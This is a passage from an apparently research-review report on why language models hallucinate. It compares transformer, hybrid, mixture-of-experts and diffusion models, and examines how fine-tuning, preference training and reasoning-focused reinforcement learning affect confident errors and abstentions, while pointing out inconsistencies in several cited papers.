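Olmo Hybrid provides a test at a more realistic size, with 7 billion parameters and up to 6 trillion training tokens. Its data and training recipe are nearly the same as those of the transformer Olmo 3 7B, but Merrill and colleagues replaced three-quarters of the attention layers with recurrent ones. The replaced layers could attend to only 4,096 tokens, and both models have some full attention, so the experiment mostly compares recurrence with short-range attention.

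| Test | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo Hybrid 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Jeopardy, base model | 60.3 | 64.0 |
| Natural Questions, base model | 32.5 | 34.8 |
| PopQA, after SFT on reasoning | 20.8 | 25.1 |
| PopQA, after SFT on instructions | 16.5 | 16.8 |
| PopQA, after DPO | 20.7 | 21.0 |
| SQuAD (questions on a passage), base model | 93.6 | 92.1 |
| CoQA (conversation about a passage), base model | 72.8 | 67.4 |

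The hybrid did slightly better on facts from memory and worse on two tests with a supplied passage, though it did better on a third, DROP. These accuracy scores don't separate wrong answers from abstentions, so they can't show which model hallucinates more. They do give another reason to doubt that recurrence causes models to forget rare facts. Training affected PopQA scores more than architecture did. After DPO, the two models were 0.3 points apart, while Olmo 3's score had changed by about 4 points from each post-training stage to the next.

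The two models differ in more than architecture. The hybrid has slightly more parameters, and its developers changed the batch size, filtered some of the later training data and added examples of tool use. They also reused a post-training recipe developed for the transformer, which may have put the hybrid at a disadvantage.

Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, looked at where the same two models differ. For every token in a set of real texts, they subtracted the hybrid's loss from the transformer's:

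Δ = log p(hybrid) − log p(transformer)

Here p is the probability a model gave to the token that actually came next. The average gap was 0.038 for content words, such as nouns and verbs, which means the hybrid gave the right content word about 4% more probability. The gap was 0.024 for words such as "the" and "of". On long repeated phrases, where the model only has to copy, the advantage almost disappeared.

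In artificial tests, the hybrid was better at remembering which of two people had a certain role, and the transformer was better at closing brackets. Confusing two people is a common error in summaries, so hybrids might make fewer of these errors. However, Li and Merrill measured how well the models predict existing text, and a model that predicts better on average can still make up facts, such as a person's birthday.

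In a mixture-of-experts model, a router selects which experts process each token, so the model could get a fact wrong even though it is stored in its parameters, because the router did not select the expert that holds it. Hu, Zhai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Awakening Dormant Experts* that this happens with rare facts because routers learn to favour common patterns.

To test the idea, they removed experts one at a time and measured how much worse the model became at predicting difficult tokens. They then gave the more important experts a bonus:

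selection score = router's score + 0.1 × measured importance

They also used more experts in layers that seemed to matter for difficult tokens and fewer in the others, which kept the total number of experts about the same. Across three models, factual accuracy on three benchmarks rose by an average of 3.1%.

So routing does affect how often these models are right. It is less clear that the method finds experts with a particular missing fact, because an expert's bonus is the same for every question. The "difficult" tokens were those that the model predicted badly, and many of them may have had nothing to do with facts. The experiment also compares each model only with itself, so it doesn't show whether mixtures of experts hallucinate more than dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Testing that would require a matched pair of models, one of each kind.

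Huang and colleagues report that Mixtral scored 31.9% on PopQA and the dense Mistral-7B scored 19.6%. However, Mixtral has several times as many total parameters, which could explain the gap.

### Diffusion models

*Lost in Diffusion* (Guo and Tan, 2026) compared two diffusion models with left-to-right ones, pairing LLaDA-8B with Llama 3 8B, which has a similar network, and Dream-7B with Qwen2.5-7B. All four were base models. Each answered 5,000 short questions drawn from Wikipedia, wrote long answers to 250 prompts, and described 2,000 made-up species and medicines. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the results.

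| Measure | Llama 3 8B | LLaDA-8B (diffusion) | Qwen2.5-7B | Dream-7B (diffusion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions: declined | 28.7% | 21.4% | 18.1% | 27.0% |
| Short questions: wrong, of those attempted | 85.94% | 95.13% | 89.06% | 92.54% |
| Short questions: right, of all | 10.3% | 3.9% | 9.1% | 6.0% |
| Long answers: claims with support | 40.8% | 27.1% | 37.6% | 34.5% |
| Invented names: treated as real | 73.4% | 87.1% | 94.1% | 98.5% |

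In both pairs, the diffusion model did worse on every measure except the share of questions declined, where a higher share isn't clearly better or worse. But Dream declined more questions than Qwen, so it answered only about 67% of all the short questions wrongly, compared with about 73% for Qwen. Someone who cared only about avoiding false answers would prefer Dream on this test, even though it also gave fewer right answers.

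The Dream pair is the better control because Dream's developers started from Qwen's finished weights and trained them further to generate text by diffusion, so the two models began with the same knowledge. LLaDA's developers trained it from scratch on different data from Llama's. On attempted short questions, the gap is about 9 points for LLaDA and 3.5 for Dream. On supported claims, it is about 14 points for LLaDA and 3 for Dream. Much of LLaDA's disadvantage may therefore come from what it learned rather than how it generates text.

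Even Dream's smaller gap could have another cause. The extra training changed Qwen's weights and may have made the model forget some facts. To rule this out, someone would have to train Qwen on the same extra text from left to right and test that version. The gap in long answers is also small enough for a slight bias in the grader, Gemini, to matter. Gemini agreed with human annotators on 84% of the claims they checked.

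More denoising steps helped Dream but not LLaDA. Guo and Tan varied the number of steps from 128 to 1,024 for answers of up to 1,024 tokens. LLaDA's score, which combines the share of supported claims with their number, stayed at about 0.27. Dream's rose steadily but reached only 0.34 at 1,024 steps, below Qwen's 0.39. Guo and Tan explain that LLaDA mostly fills in text from left to right anyway, whereas Dream departs from that order more often. With more steps, both models fill in fewer tokens at once, but they still can't correct earlier ones.

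Guo and Tan also describe three failures that come from the diffusion process:

- Premature termination: the model fills in an end marker too early, often because parts of the answer that it wrote separately don't fit together.
- Incomplete denoising: the answer collapses into fragments that look like language but have no content.
- Context intrusion: the answer suddenly changes to an unrelated topic, such as a coding tutorial, because the model has filled in a stray number or keyword further ahead and then writes towards it.

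In a sample of 200 outputs, the most common failure was incomplete denoising for LLaDA (60%) and context intrusion for Dream (58%). Premature termination affected 18% of LLaDA's outputs and 13% of Dream's. Some outputs had more than one of these problems. The paper describes the sample as "hallucinated outputs" in one place and "broken outputs" in another, so the percentages may not apply to all of the models' errors. Many of these outputs aren't plausible enough to count as hallucinations. If the grader counted them as wrong answers, part of the measured difference comes from how often the models break down.

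In all four instruction-tuned pairs, the diffusion model accepted fewer invented names, but often not because it could tell them from real ones. Dream-7B-Instruct tended to refuse any question about a medicine, real or not. LLaDA2.0-mini, a mixture-of-experts diffusion model, accepted 39% of the names, compared with 80% for the left-to-right model it came from. But nearly half of its refusals began with the same stock phrase, so it may simply have learned to refuse more often.

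An experiment by Sadi and colleagues also gives reason to doubt that revising text would fix many factual errors. They took 111 wrong answers from three left-to-right assistants, replaced the first false fact in each with the correct one, and let the model continue. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%, but inserting a different false fact reduced later errors about as much. When the researchers asked for the fact on its own, the models got it right only twice in 111 attempts, so the ability to revise would not have given a diffusion model the correct fact.

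### One diffusion model that does better

The results are less one-sided for models that describe pictures. In *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026) had six diffusion models and four conventional ones describe 500 photographs, and counted the objects in each caption that weren't in the picture. Dream-VL, a diffusion model, had the lowest rate, with 11.7% of the objects it mentioned absent from the picture. The best conventional model, InternVL2.5, had a rate of 12.6%. The other five diffusion models ranged from 15% to 20%.

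Dream-VL's lead is small, and with only 500 pictures it could be partly chance. InternVL2.5 was more accurate than Dream-VL on yes/no questions about whether an object was present. Still, the result shows that a model that generates text by diffusion doesn't necessarily hallucinate more than every left-to-right model.

Two comparisons in the study give more evidence about the cause. Dimple, a diffusion model, was trained on the same data as the conventional LLaVA-Next, yet 19.6% of the objects in its captions were not in the images, compared with 14.5% for LLaVA-Next. When Atabuzzaman and Thomas made Dimple write from left to right, one token at a time, without changing its weights, its rate fell to 16.2%. The same change lowered the rate for another diffusion model, LaViDa-LLaDA, only from 18.4% to 17.5%.

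Atabuzzaman and Thomas conclude that the order in which a model writes words affects fluency much more than hallucination. That fits the results for LaViDa-LLaDA, but for Dimple, changing the order removed about two-thirds of the hallucination gap with LLaVA-Next. The remaining third could come from diffusion training or from other differences between the two models, such as the part that processes images.

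### Shared data and a cleaner experiment

Hallucination has been observed in all of these designs. For base models, this agrees with the theorem of Kalai and colleagues, which doesn't depend on architecture. Architecture may still matter, and the shared cause need not be something about neural networks.

The models have too much else in common. Pythia and Mamba were trained on the same dataset, the two Olmo models on mostly the same data as each other, and Dream inherited its knowledge from Qwen's weights. Even unrelated developers train on overlapping parts of the web and use similar post-training. Diffusion models still share the objective of matching human text, whether or not it is true, because they are trained to fill in masked tokens.

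Training both models on the same data is the right way to find out what a change of architecture does, but it can't explain an error that both models make. If Pythia and Mamba both get an obscure date wrong, the reason could be that the date was rare in the Pile, that their training rewarded a plausible guess, or both. To separate these explanations, researchers have to change the data while keeping the architecture fixed, and then repeat the change in other architectures. Miao and Kearns did something like this with very simple models and small transformers, but not with recurrent or diffusion models. Sadi and colleagues list this kind of experiment as future work.

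A cleaner experiment would train transformers, recurrent models, hybrids and diffusion models from scratch on the same text, with the same tokenizer and similar model sizes and amounts of computation. The text would include biographies of invented people, with some facts appearing once, some a hundred times and some never, so that the researchers would know exactly what each model could have learned. They would vary the share of rare facts between runs. Each architecture would need its own learning rate and several runs, since settings tuned for transformers could put the others at a disadvantage and the result of a single run could be due to chance.

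The tests would have to be easy enough for the models to get some answers right, unlike the SimpleQA questions, of which Pythia and Mamba answered three out of 200 correctly. Researchers would also have to count wrong answers and abstentions separately, before and after identical post-training, and separate questions answered from memory from questions about a supplied text.

Merrill and colleagues trained transformers, recurrent models and hybrids at seven sizes, from 60 million to a billion parameters, with the same data and optimiser settings. They measured prediction loss and standard benchmark performance, but not hallucination. Adding invented biographies to the training data in similar runs would show whether false answers rise with the share of rare facts in every design, or whether one design learns to abstain where the others guess. This experiment wouldn't test the effect of the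 training objective, because all of these models share it. Testing that would require training at least some of the models on a signal that depends on whether a statement is true.

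## Experiments on supervised fine-tuning and preference training

Post-training usually makes a language model more certain of its answers, including the wrong ones. In five pairs of open models, the post-trained model gave 10 to 35 times as many highly confident wrong answers as its base model. But post-training can also teach a model to decline questions, and it can cut the number of false claims by more than half when researchers design it to improve factuality.

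### Fine-tuning on facts a model doesn't know

The example answers in SFT come from people or stronger models, so they often contain facts the base model never learned. Researchers had long suspected that imitating such answers teaches a model to state things it hasn't learned.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, with short questions such as "Where is Paris located?" They collected 170 answers from the model to each question, varying the worked examples in the prompt, and counted a fact as unknown if every answer was wrong. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts and tested each version on other questions. The fine-tuned models always gave an answer, so lower accuracy meant more false answers.

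The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When the researchers stopped training after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had learned few of the unknown facts, and they did almost no harm. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and accuracy on other questions was lower. A simple equation fits the results well (R² of 0.86):

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned ÷ all examples)

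In the most extreme case, the fine-tuning set contained only unknown facts. Accuracy on the facts the model had known best was still 95.6% after early stopping, but only 55.8% after 50 passes.

Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". When half the training questions were unknown and training stopped early, the model trained on the original answers got 43% of all test questions right and 57% wrong. The model trained on the relabelled answers got about 36% right and 22% wrong, and declined to answer the rest.

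The earlier study tested only one model, but *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In a small Qwen model, accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned new facts. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

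The two papers explain the damage differently. Gekhman and colleagues think the model learns to answer without knowing, since errors also rose on kinds of question absent from the fine-tuning data. Kaplan and colleagues think that new facts interfere with similar old ones. They taught a model which countries invented places were in, giving some places realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others random codes. After a million new facts, accuracy on known facts had fallen by 39 points with the realistic names but by no more than 4 with the codes. If the model had simply learned to answer without knowing, the harm should have been similar in both cases.

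This is good evidence about how models lose facts they had learned. It doesn't show whether fine-tuning makes a model guess more on questions it could never answer, where a habit of guessing may well matter.

Kaplan and colleagues reduced the drop in accuracy from 15 points to 2 by penalising the model for drifting from its own earlier outputs, and the model still learned the new facts. The problem may also be smaller in practice, since ordinary SFT on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, lowered accuracy on held-out facts only from 82.0% to 79.5%.

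The mix of new and known facts also matters. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, trained models on invented biographies. The data did the most harm when every fact in one category, such as university subjects, was new, even if that category was a small part of the data. Adding a few known facts late in training undid much of the harm.

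### Confident errors before and after post-training

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts wrong answers, as these experiments do, but also measures how sure the model was of them. (This is a different Huang from the one who compared architectures.) It tests five base models and their instruction-tuned versions, which are the assistants that the developers made from them. Each model was asked 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA.

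They measured confidence with a sequence probability, the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens:

p̄ = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(1/T)

p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token of its answer, and T is the number of tokens. An answer counts as confident if p̄ is at least 0.95. This standard is looser than it sounds, because an answer can meet it even if the probability of the whole answer is below 0.95. For example, if the first token of a four-token name has a probability of 0.82 and the other three are certain, the whole name has a probability of 0.82, but p̄ is 0.95.

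| Model | Accuracy, base → tuned | Confident errors, base → tuned | Wrong, of confident answers, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3% → 41.6% | 97 → 1,366 | 4% → 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% → 37.9% | 50 → 1,768 | 3% → 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3% → 45.6% | 38 → 596 | 3% → 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7% → 47.6% | 56 → 560 | 3% → 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% → 43.4% | 104 → 2,061 | 4% → 23% |

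In the Mistral-7B row, nearly all of the increase in confident wrong answers comes from the tuned model giving its wrong answers a higher probability. The base model gave 10,622 wrong answers, of which 97 (0.9%) were confident. The tuned model gave 12,971, of which 1,366 (10.5%) were confident. If the confident share had stayed at 0.9%, the extra mistakes would have raised the count only to about 118.

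Confident right answers also increased, from 2,378 to 4,133. But the share of confident answers that were wrong rose from 4% in the base model to 25% in the tuned one.

Huang and colleagues also report the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into ten groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (group's share of all answers) × |group's accuracy − group's average confidence|

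Mistral-7B's expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, rose from 0.097 to 0.378, or from about 10 percentage points to 38.

Most of the confident errors are real rather than grading mistakes, since two annotators checked 500 of them and confirmed 493. In one, the tuned Mistral-7B named Guillermo del Toro as the director of *Star Wars*. When the researchers sampled ten new answers at random, 68% of the confident errors recurred, so asking again often doesn't help.

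### Conflicting numbers in the paper

Huang and colleagues report three counts of confident errors for the Mistral-7B base model: 97 in the main results, 63 in a test of prompt formats and 186 in a comparison of training stages. The count of 186 is for an older release of the model. The count of 63 matches a breakdown by dataset (42 errors on PopQA and 21 on TriviaQA) and probably comes from a separate run.

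That breakdown contradicts the main accuracy results. It implies that Mistral-7B's accuracy across both datasets rose from about 36% to 48% after post-training, whereas the main results show a fall from 52.3% to 41.6%. The other models in the breakdown also improved. The reported fall in accuracy is therefore unreliable.

The rise in confident errors is better supported because it appears in every version of the results, but its size varies a lot. Qwen3-8B has the largest increase in the main results (35-fold) but the smallest in the test of prompt formats (10-fold).

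### The chat format or the training?

Chat assistants normally receive questions inside a template that marks where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Huang and colleagues removed the template to see whether it caused the overconfidence.

| Model | Confident errors: base | Tuned, with template | Tuned, without template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
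| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

Without the template, the tuned models still made 4.1 to 13.7 times as many confident errors as the base models. (The paper's introduction gives the range as 4.1 to 6.0, which leaves out Mistral.) The researchers conclude that changes to the models' parameters explain most of the effect, but their counts support this only for Mistral. Removing the template eliminated about 85% of the extra confident errors for Llama, 66% for Qwen, and 49% for Mistral.

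The prompts also differed in more than the template. The base models received an instruction and two worked examples, while the tuned models without the template received only the question.

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) ran a cleaner comparison by giving base and tuned models the same prompt. They tested six pairs of models, with up to 70 billion parameters, on the multiple-choice exam MMLU. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average but also raised the ECE by 13.1 points. Using the chat template added only 2.7 points more. At least for multiple-choice questions, the training seems to affect calibration much more than the chat template does.

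Base models are also well calibrated under a different measure. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models that answered directly were well calibrated, but instruction-tuned models weren't reliably so. Closing a gap between confidence and accuracy lowers the pretraining loss, as in Kalai and colleagues' argument about δ, but preference optimisation doesn't apply the same pressure to close it.

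### One stage at a time

Comparing a base model with a finished assistant can't show which stage of post-training is responsible. Huang and colleagues therefore tested Tulu 3, a series of models built on Llama 3.1 8B that includes a version released after each stage. The first two columns give shares of all 22,267 questions.

| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Wrong, of confident answers |
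|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.49% | 0.28% | 4% |
| After SFT | 13.25% | 1.16% | 8% |
| After DPO | 21.29% | 2.79% | 12% |
| After RLVR | 24.62% | 3.83% | 13% |

Every training stage added confident errors. SFT quadrupled them, and DPO added the most. By the end there were nearly 14 times as many as at the start, but confident correct answers also nearly quadrupled, so the share of confident answers that were wrong only about tripled.

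In a second series, based on Mistral-7B, confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after SFT and then rose to 655 after DPO. The fall is misleading because the SFT model answered in full sentences. Ordinary words such as "the" and "is" often have several good alternatives, so they lower the answer's average probability even when the model assigns high probability to the fact itself. With a threshold of 0.80 instead of 0.95, the SFT model made 1,473 confident errors, slightly more than the base model's 1,341.

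SFT doesn't always damage calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning separately, using the same data, which included exercises in judging its own answers. SFT gave an average expected calibration error (ECE) of only 0.034, whereas the other two methods left the model poorly calibrated. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) applied label smoothing during SFT on data from Tulu 3. This technique sets the target probability for the correct token slightly below 100%, and it reduced calibration error with little effect on accuracy.

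A simpler repair is to raise a setting called the temperature after training, which flattens all of a model's probabilities. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), a single temperature adjustment largely fixed the calibration of an early assistant trained on human preferences. It probably wouldn't be enough for the tuned Mistral-7B, because flattening lowers confidence but does little to change which answers the model is most sure of. When that model's confident answers were ranked by confidence, 21% of even the top 70% were wrong.

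### Where the confidence appears inside the model

Huang and colleagues used the logit lens to look for where a model settles on a wrong answer. A transformer processes text through a stack of layers, and normally only the last one produces scores for the next token. The logit lens applies that final scoring step to earlier layers, showing which token would score highest at each.

In Mistral-7B, the gap between the top two scores stayed close to zero for about the first 85% of the layers. It then grew to more than 4 points, which makes the top token about 55 times as likely as the second. The pattern was almost the same for confident right answers and confident wrong ones. On average, the tuned model settled on its wrong answers at layer 28.4 of 32, and the base model at layer 27.9.

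This result shows where confidence appears, but it is weak evidence that post-training caused it to appear there. The researchers selected only answers that ended with high confidence, which guaranteed a large final gap in both models. Post-training changed how often such answers occur much more than where they form.

When the models were confidently wrong, they often still ranked the correct answer near the top. On TriviaQA, the first token of the correct answer had a median rank of 5 or 6 among all possible tokens. On PopQA, which covers more obscure subjects, the median rank was 16 for Qwen and 42 for Mistral.

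In their appendix, Huang and colleagues report that a simple classifier using internal activity from halfway through Mistral-7B distinguished confident right answers from confident wrong ones fairly well. It scored about 0.75 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This seems to contradict their statement that the model's internal activity gives "no early warning signal" of a confident error. Such a signal can exist even when the model doesn't hold the correct answer.

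### A limit on preference training

Huang and colleagues blame much of the overconfidence on the DPO objective, which trains a model to separate a preferred answer from a rejected one:

loss = −log σ(βΔ)

Δ = log [π(preferred) / π₀(preferred)] − log [π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)]

Here π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy from before DPO, β is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss keeps falling as Δ grows, so training always favors widening the gap, even if the model has no information about which answer is true. DPO can also widen the gap by making the rejected answer less likely, so this doesn't prove that DPO must make a model overconfident.

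Their remedy is a ceiling, M, on the gap:

loss = −log σ(min(βΔ, M))

M = 3.8 × exp(−H / log |V|)

H is the entropy, or spread, of the frozen copy's probabilities for the first token, and |V| is its vocabulary size. M is 3.8 when the copy assigns all the probability to one token and falls to about 1.4 when all tokens are equally likely. Once βΔ reaches the ceiling, the loss stops falling and no longer pushes βΔ higher.

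The researchers trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on 3,000 preference pairs with each version of DPO. After eight passes through the data, the standard version made 2,409 confident errors and the limited version made 1,559, a reduction of 35.3%. After one pass, the reduction was only 2.4%, from 1,630 to 1,591. The 35.3% reduction mostly shows that the ceiling protects a model from overtraining.

The limited version also doesn't undo the damage from earlier post-training. It finished with 1,480 confident errors, at least 15 times as many as the real base model. Huang and colleagues report that this is fewer than the 1,615 made by their "base" model, but that model is Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training.

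### When a model may decline

Users don't normally see token probabilities, and a model could give a wrong name a probability of 97% while writing "I'm not sure, but it may be". Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore also asked models to state their confidence, as a percentage or in words such as "high". The instruction-tuned models were again worse calibrated than the base models. They also stated more confidence in an answer when the prompt presented it as their own than when it came from the user. However, a prompt that asks for a confidence rating differs from an ordinary conversation.

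In their main experiment, Huang and colleagues instructed the tuned models to reply with "only the entity name", which did not allow them to express doubt or decline. When they added an instruction to say "I do not know" if unsure, Qwen3-8B dropped 75% of its confident errors, but also 35% of its confident right answers. Mistral-7B-Instruct dropped only 8% of its errors. The paper's main text presents this method less favourably because it combines the small benefit for a Llama model with the large loss of right answers for Qwen.

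*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) gives a better view of post-training because its questions are more open. The researchers asked Olmo 3 7B for biographies of 500 people and checked each claim against Wikipedia. The model refused 9 requests after SFT, 200 after DPO and 229 after RLVR, while the share of its claims that Wikipedia supported rose from 30.7% to 45.7% and then 51.8%. These figures imply that unsupported claims fell from about 10,500 after SFT to 4,500 after RLVR, while supported ones rose slightly.

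The same sequence of stages increased confident errors in Tulu 3 and reduced false claims in Olmo 3. The models and questions differ, but the results are compatible, since a model can become overconfident in the answers it gives while getting better at declining questions it can't answer. Refusals seem to account for much of Olmo 3's improvement. On WildHalu, a broader test on which Olmo 3 refused at most 29 of 500 requests, the share of supported claims rose only from 77.9% after SFT to 78.5% after RLVR.

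Most of the models in these experiments are open and have fewer than 15 billion parameters. The developers of the leading closed models don't release the base models, so outsiders can't run the same comparison on them. The closed models decline questions on AA-Omniscience at very different rates, which suggests that their post-training differs a good deal too.

### Training for factuality

Standard preference data can reward a false answer because it sounds better than a true one. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, changed DPO to prevent this. They labelled each answer as factual or not, swapped any pair in which the preferred answer was less factual, and gave more weight to pairs with a clear difference. All seven open models they tested hallucinated less with this method than with standard DPO or no further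 training. For Qwen3-8B, the hallucination rate in their evaluation fell from 0.424 to 0.084.

Factuality can conflict with other goals. In *FLAME* (2024), preference training for instruction following alone encouraged long, detailed answers and could make a model less factual. Training for factuality alone improved instruction following less, while training for both at once improved both. FLAME also changes SFT by replacing human answers to factual questions with the base model's own. When Becker and colleagues tested this change by itself, it was no better than ordinary SFT, probably because the model's own answers also contain errors.

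Becker and colleagues' own method checks each claim in a training answer by asking the base model several questions about it. If the model doesn't reproduce the claim consistently, another model rewrites the answer without it. On biographies, a Qwen3-4B model trained this way made about 2,000 unsupported claims, compared with 9,000 after ordinary SFT. But supported claims also fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561, and refusals rose from 4 to 252 out of 500. Most of the refusals concerned people about whom the ordinary SFT model had made things up.

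To test whether known claims were the cause, the researchers trained three versions with the same number of example answers and refusals, varying only the share of factual claims that the base model knew.

| Known claims in the training answers | Biographies refused (of 500) | Claims with support |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |

The versions trained on 0% and 50% known claims behaved almost identically, so removing only some of the unknown claims may not help much. The answers in the 0% version were also somewhat shorter, and the researchers tested only one model. Still, all three versions were trained on the same 302 refusals, and only the one whose other answers stayed within the base model's knowledge learned to refuse often. Gekhman and colleagues' explanation would predict this, since a model whose training answers regularly go beyond what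 it knows would learn to answer even questions it could never answer correctly.

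## Experiments on reinforcement learning and reasoning models

The usual reward for training models to reason often makes them hallucinate more, but reasoning training doesn't have to have this effect. Models get this reward only for correct final answers, and they almost stop saying "I don't know" when trained with it. When researchers kept the algorithm and changed only the reward, the share of questions that one Llama model answered wrongly fell from 63% to about 20%. An experiment from November 2026 also found that a model trained with the usual reward can learn false statements from its own reasoning.

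### OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini

OpenAI (2025) reported that o3 hallucinated about twice as often as the older o1 on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. This result comes from the April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, a summary of safety tests.

| Model | PersonQA: right | PersonQA: hallucinated | SimpleQA: right | SimpleQA: hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 47% | 44% |
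| o3 | 59% | 33% | 49% | 51% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 20% | 79% |

OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models know less. It explained o3's results by saying that the model makes more claims overall, both right and wrong. OpenAI added that it didn't understand the cause and that more research was needed.

The system card doesn't define the denominator of its hallucination rates. If they are shares of all questions, o1 left 37% of PersonQA unanswered and o3 only 8%. Out of every 100 questions, o3 would have attempted 29 more than o1, getting 12 more right and 17 more wrong. Much of the increase in hallucinations would come from o3 trying questions that o1 declined.

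Both o1 and o3 are reasoning models, so this comparison can't show what reasoning training does to an ordinary model. Later reasoning models also didn't all repeat o3's higher hallucination rate. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave far fewer wrong answers than o4-mini, mostly because it declined more questions. Current leading models differ widely in how often they guess on AA-Omniscience.

### Opposite results for the same model

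Two studies from 2025 disagreed about DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, compared six pairs of models. One model in each pair had gone through large-scale reinforcement learning or had learned to imitate another model's long reasoning. In their tests, the reasoning models hallucinated much more. (The NeurIPS conference published the paper under the title *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*.)

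Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, tested twelve pairs of models and found that whether reasoning models hallucinate more depends on how they were trained. DeepSeek-R1 was one of the models that improved.

| Test | Study | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Li and Ng | 53.0% | 45.2% |
| HaluEval-QA | Li and Ng | 70.6% | 51.8% |
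| HalluQA | Li and Ng | 59.1% | 51.1% |
| SimpleQA | Yao and colleagues | 23.8% | 28.5% |
| TriviaQA | Yao and colleagues | 76.8% | 79.0% |

All five rows give the share of truthful or correct answers, so higher is better. SimpleQA and TriviaQA test recall of facts, and a model may recall the right answer while writing out what it knows. TruthfulQA consists largely of questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. In HaluEval-QA, the model has to pick the true answer from two options.

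Two of the HaluEval-QA scores are below the 50% that random guessing would give. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, scored 11.6%, and the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 38.4%. A model can score that low only if it systematically prefers the false answer or often fails to reply in the expected form, so some of the measured hallucination may be a formatting problem.

OpenAI's o1 is an exception in Li and Ng's own results. It is one of the best-known reasoning models, and it beat GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, on all three tests, so their title is too general.

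Yao and colleagues measured only accuracy, which doesn't distinguish a wrong answer from an abstention. By that measure o3 improved on o1, since it got more questions right on both of OpenAI's tests. DeepSeek-R1 could likewise have become both more accurate and more prone to guessing.

### Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or both

Yao and colleagues sorted their reasoning models by how the developers had trained them. Some had received SFT on long reasoning and then reinforcement learning, and others only one of the two. The table gives the range of accuracy changes, in percentage points, from the ordinary model to the reasoning model.

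| Training | Pairs | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 4 | +0.6 to +4.7 | +2.2 to +4.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 3 | −3.8 to +0.6 | −29.9 to −5.6 |
| SFT only | 5 | −5.0 to +0.1 | −16.0 to +1.7 |

They conclude that combining the two stages reduces hallucination and that either stage alone increases it. The pattern is clear, but the comparison isn't controlled, because they tested models that others had already released. They acknowledge that a proper experiment would hold the data and the amount of training constant.

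The starting points also differ. Three of the four models in the top row are compared with finished assistants, and one of those comparisons is Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on and off, which involves no difference in training. The models in the other two rows are compared with base models, which had three worked examples to show them the format. GLM-4-Z1-32B is the useful exception because it went through both stages and still beat its own base model, by 0.6 points on SimpleQA and 2.7 on TriviaQA.

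Some of the losses after reinforcement learning alone aren't hallucinations in the usual sense. DeepMath-Zero, whose TriviaQA score fell by 20 points, kept returning to the same flawed idea in 18% of its SimpleQA errors. In one example, it repeated an invented line from *House of the Dragon* until it ran out of space, without ever giving an answer. In about 5% of its errors, the final answer didn't match the reasoning before it. The corresponding rates for GLM-4-Z1-32B were about 6% and 1%.

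Yao and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning or SFT alone erases information about uncertainty inside the model. Their published figures can't support this. The table is supposed to show how well a classifier predicts, from the model's internal activity, whether an answer is right, but nine of the ten numbers are identical to the models' TriviaQA scores, apparently because of a copying error.

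The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) still described the effect of the full pipeline as debated.

### Problems with no answer

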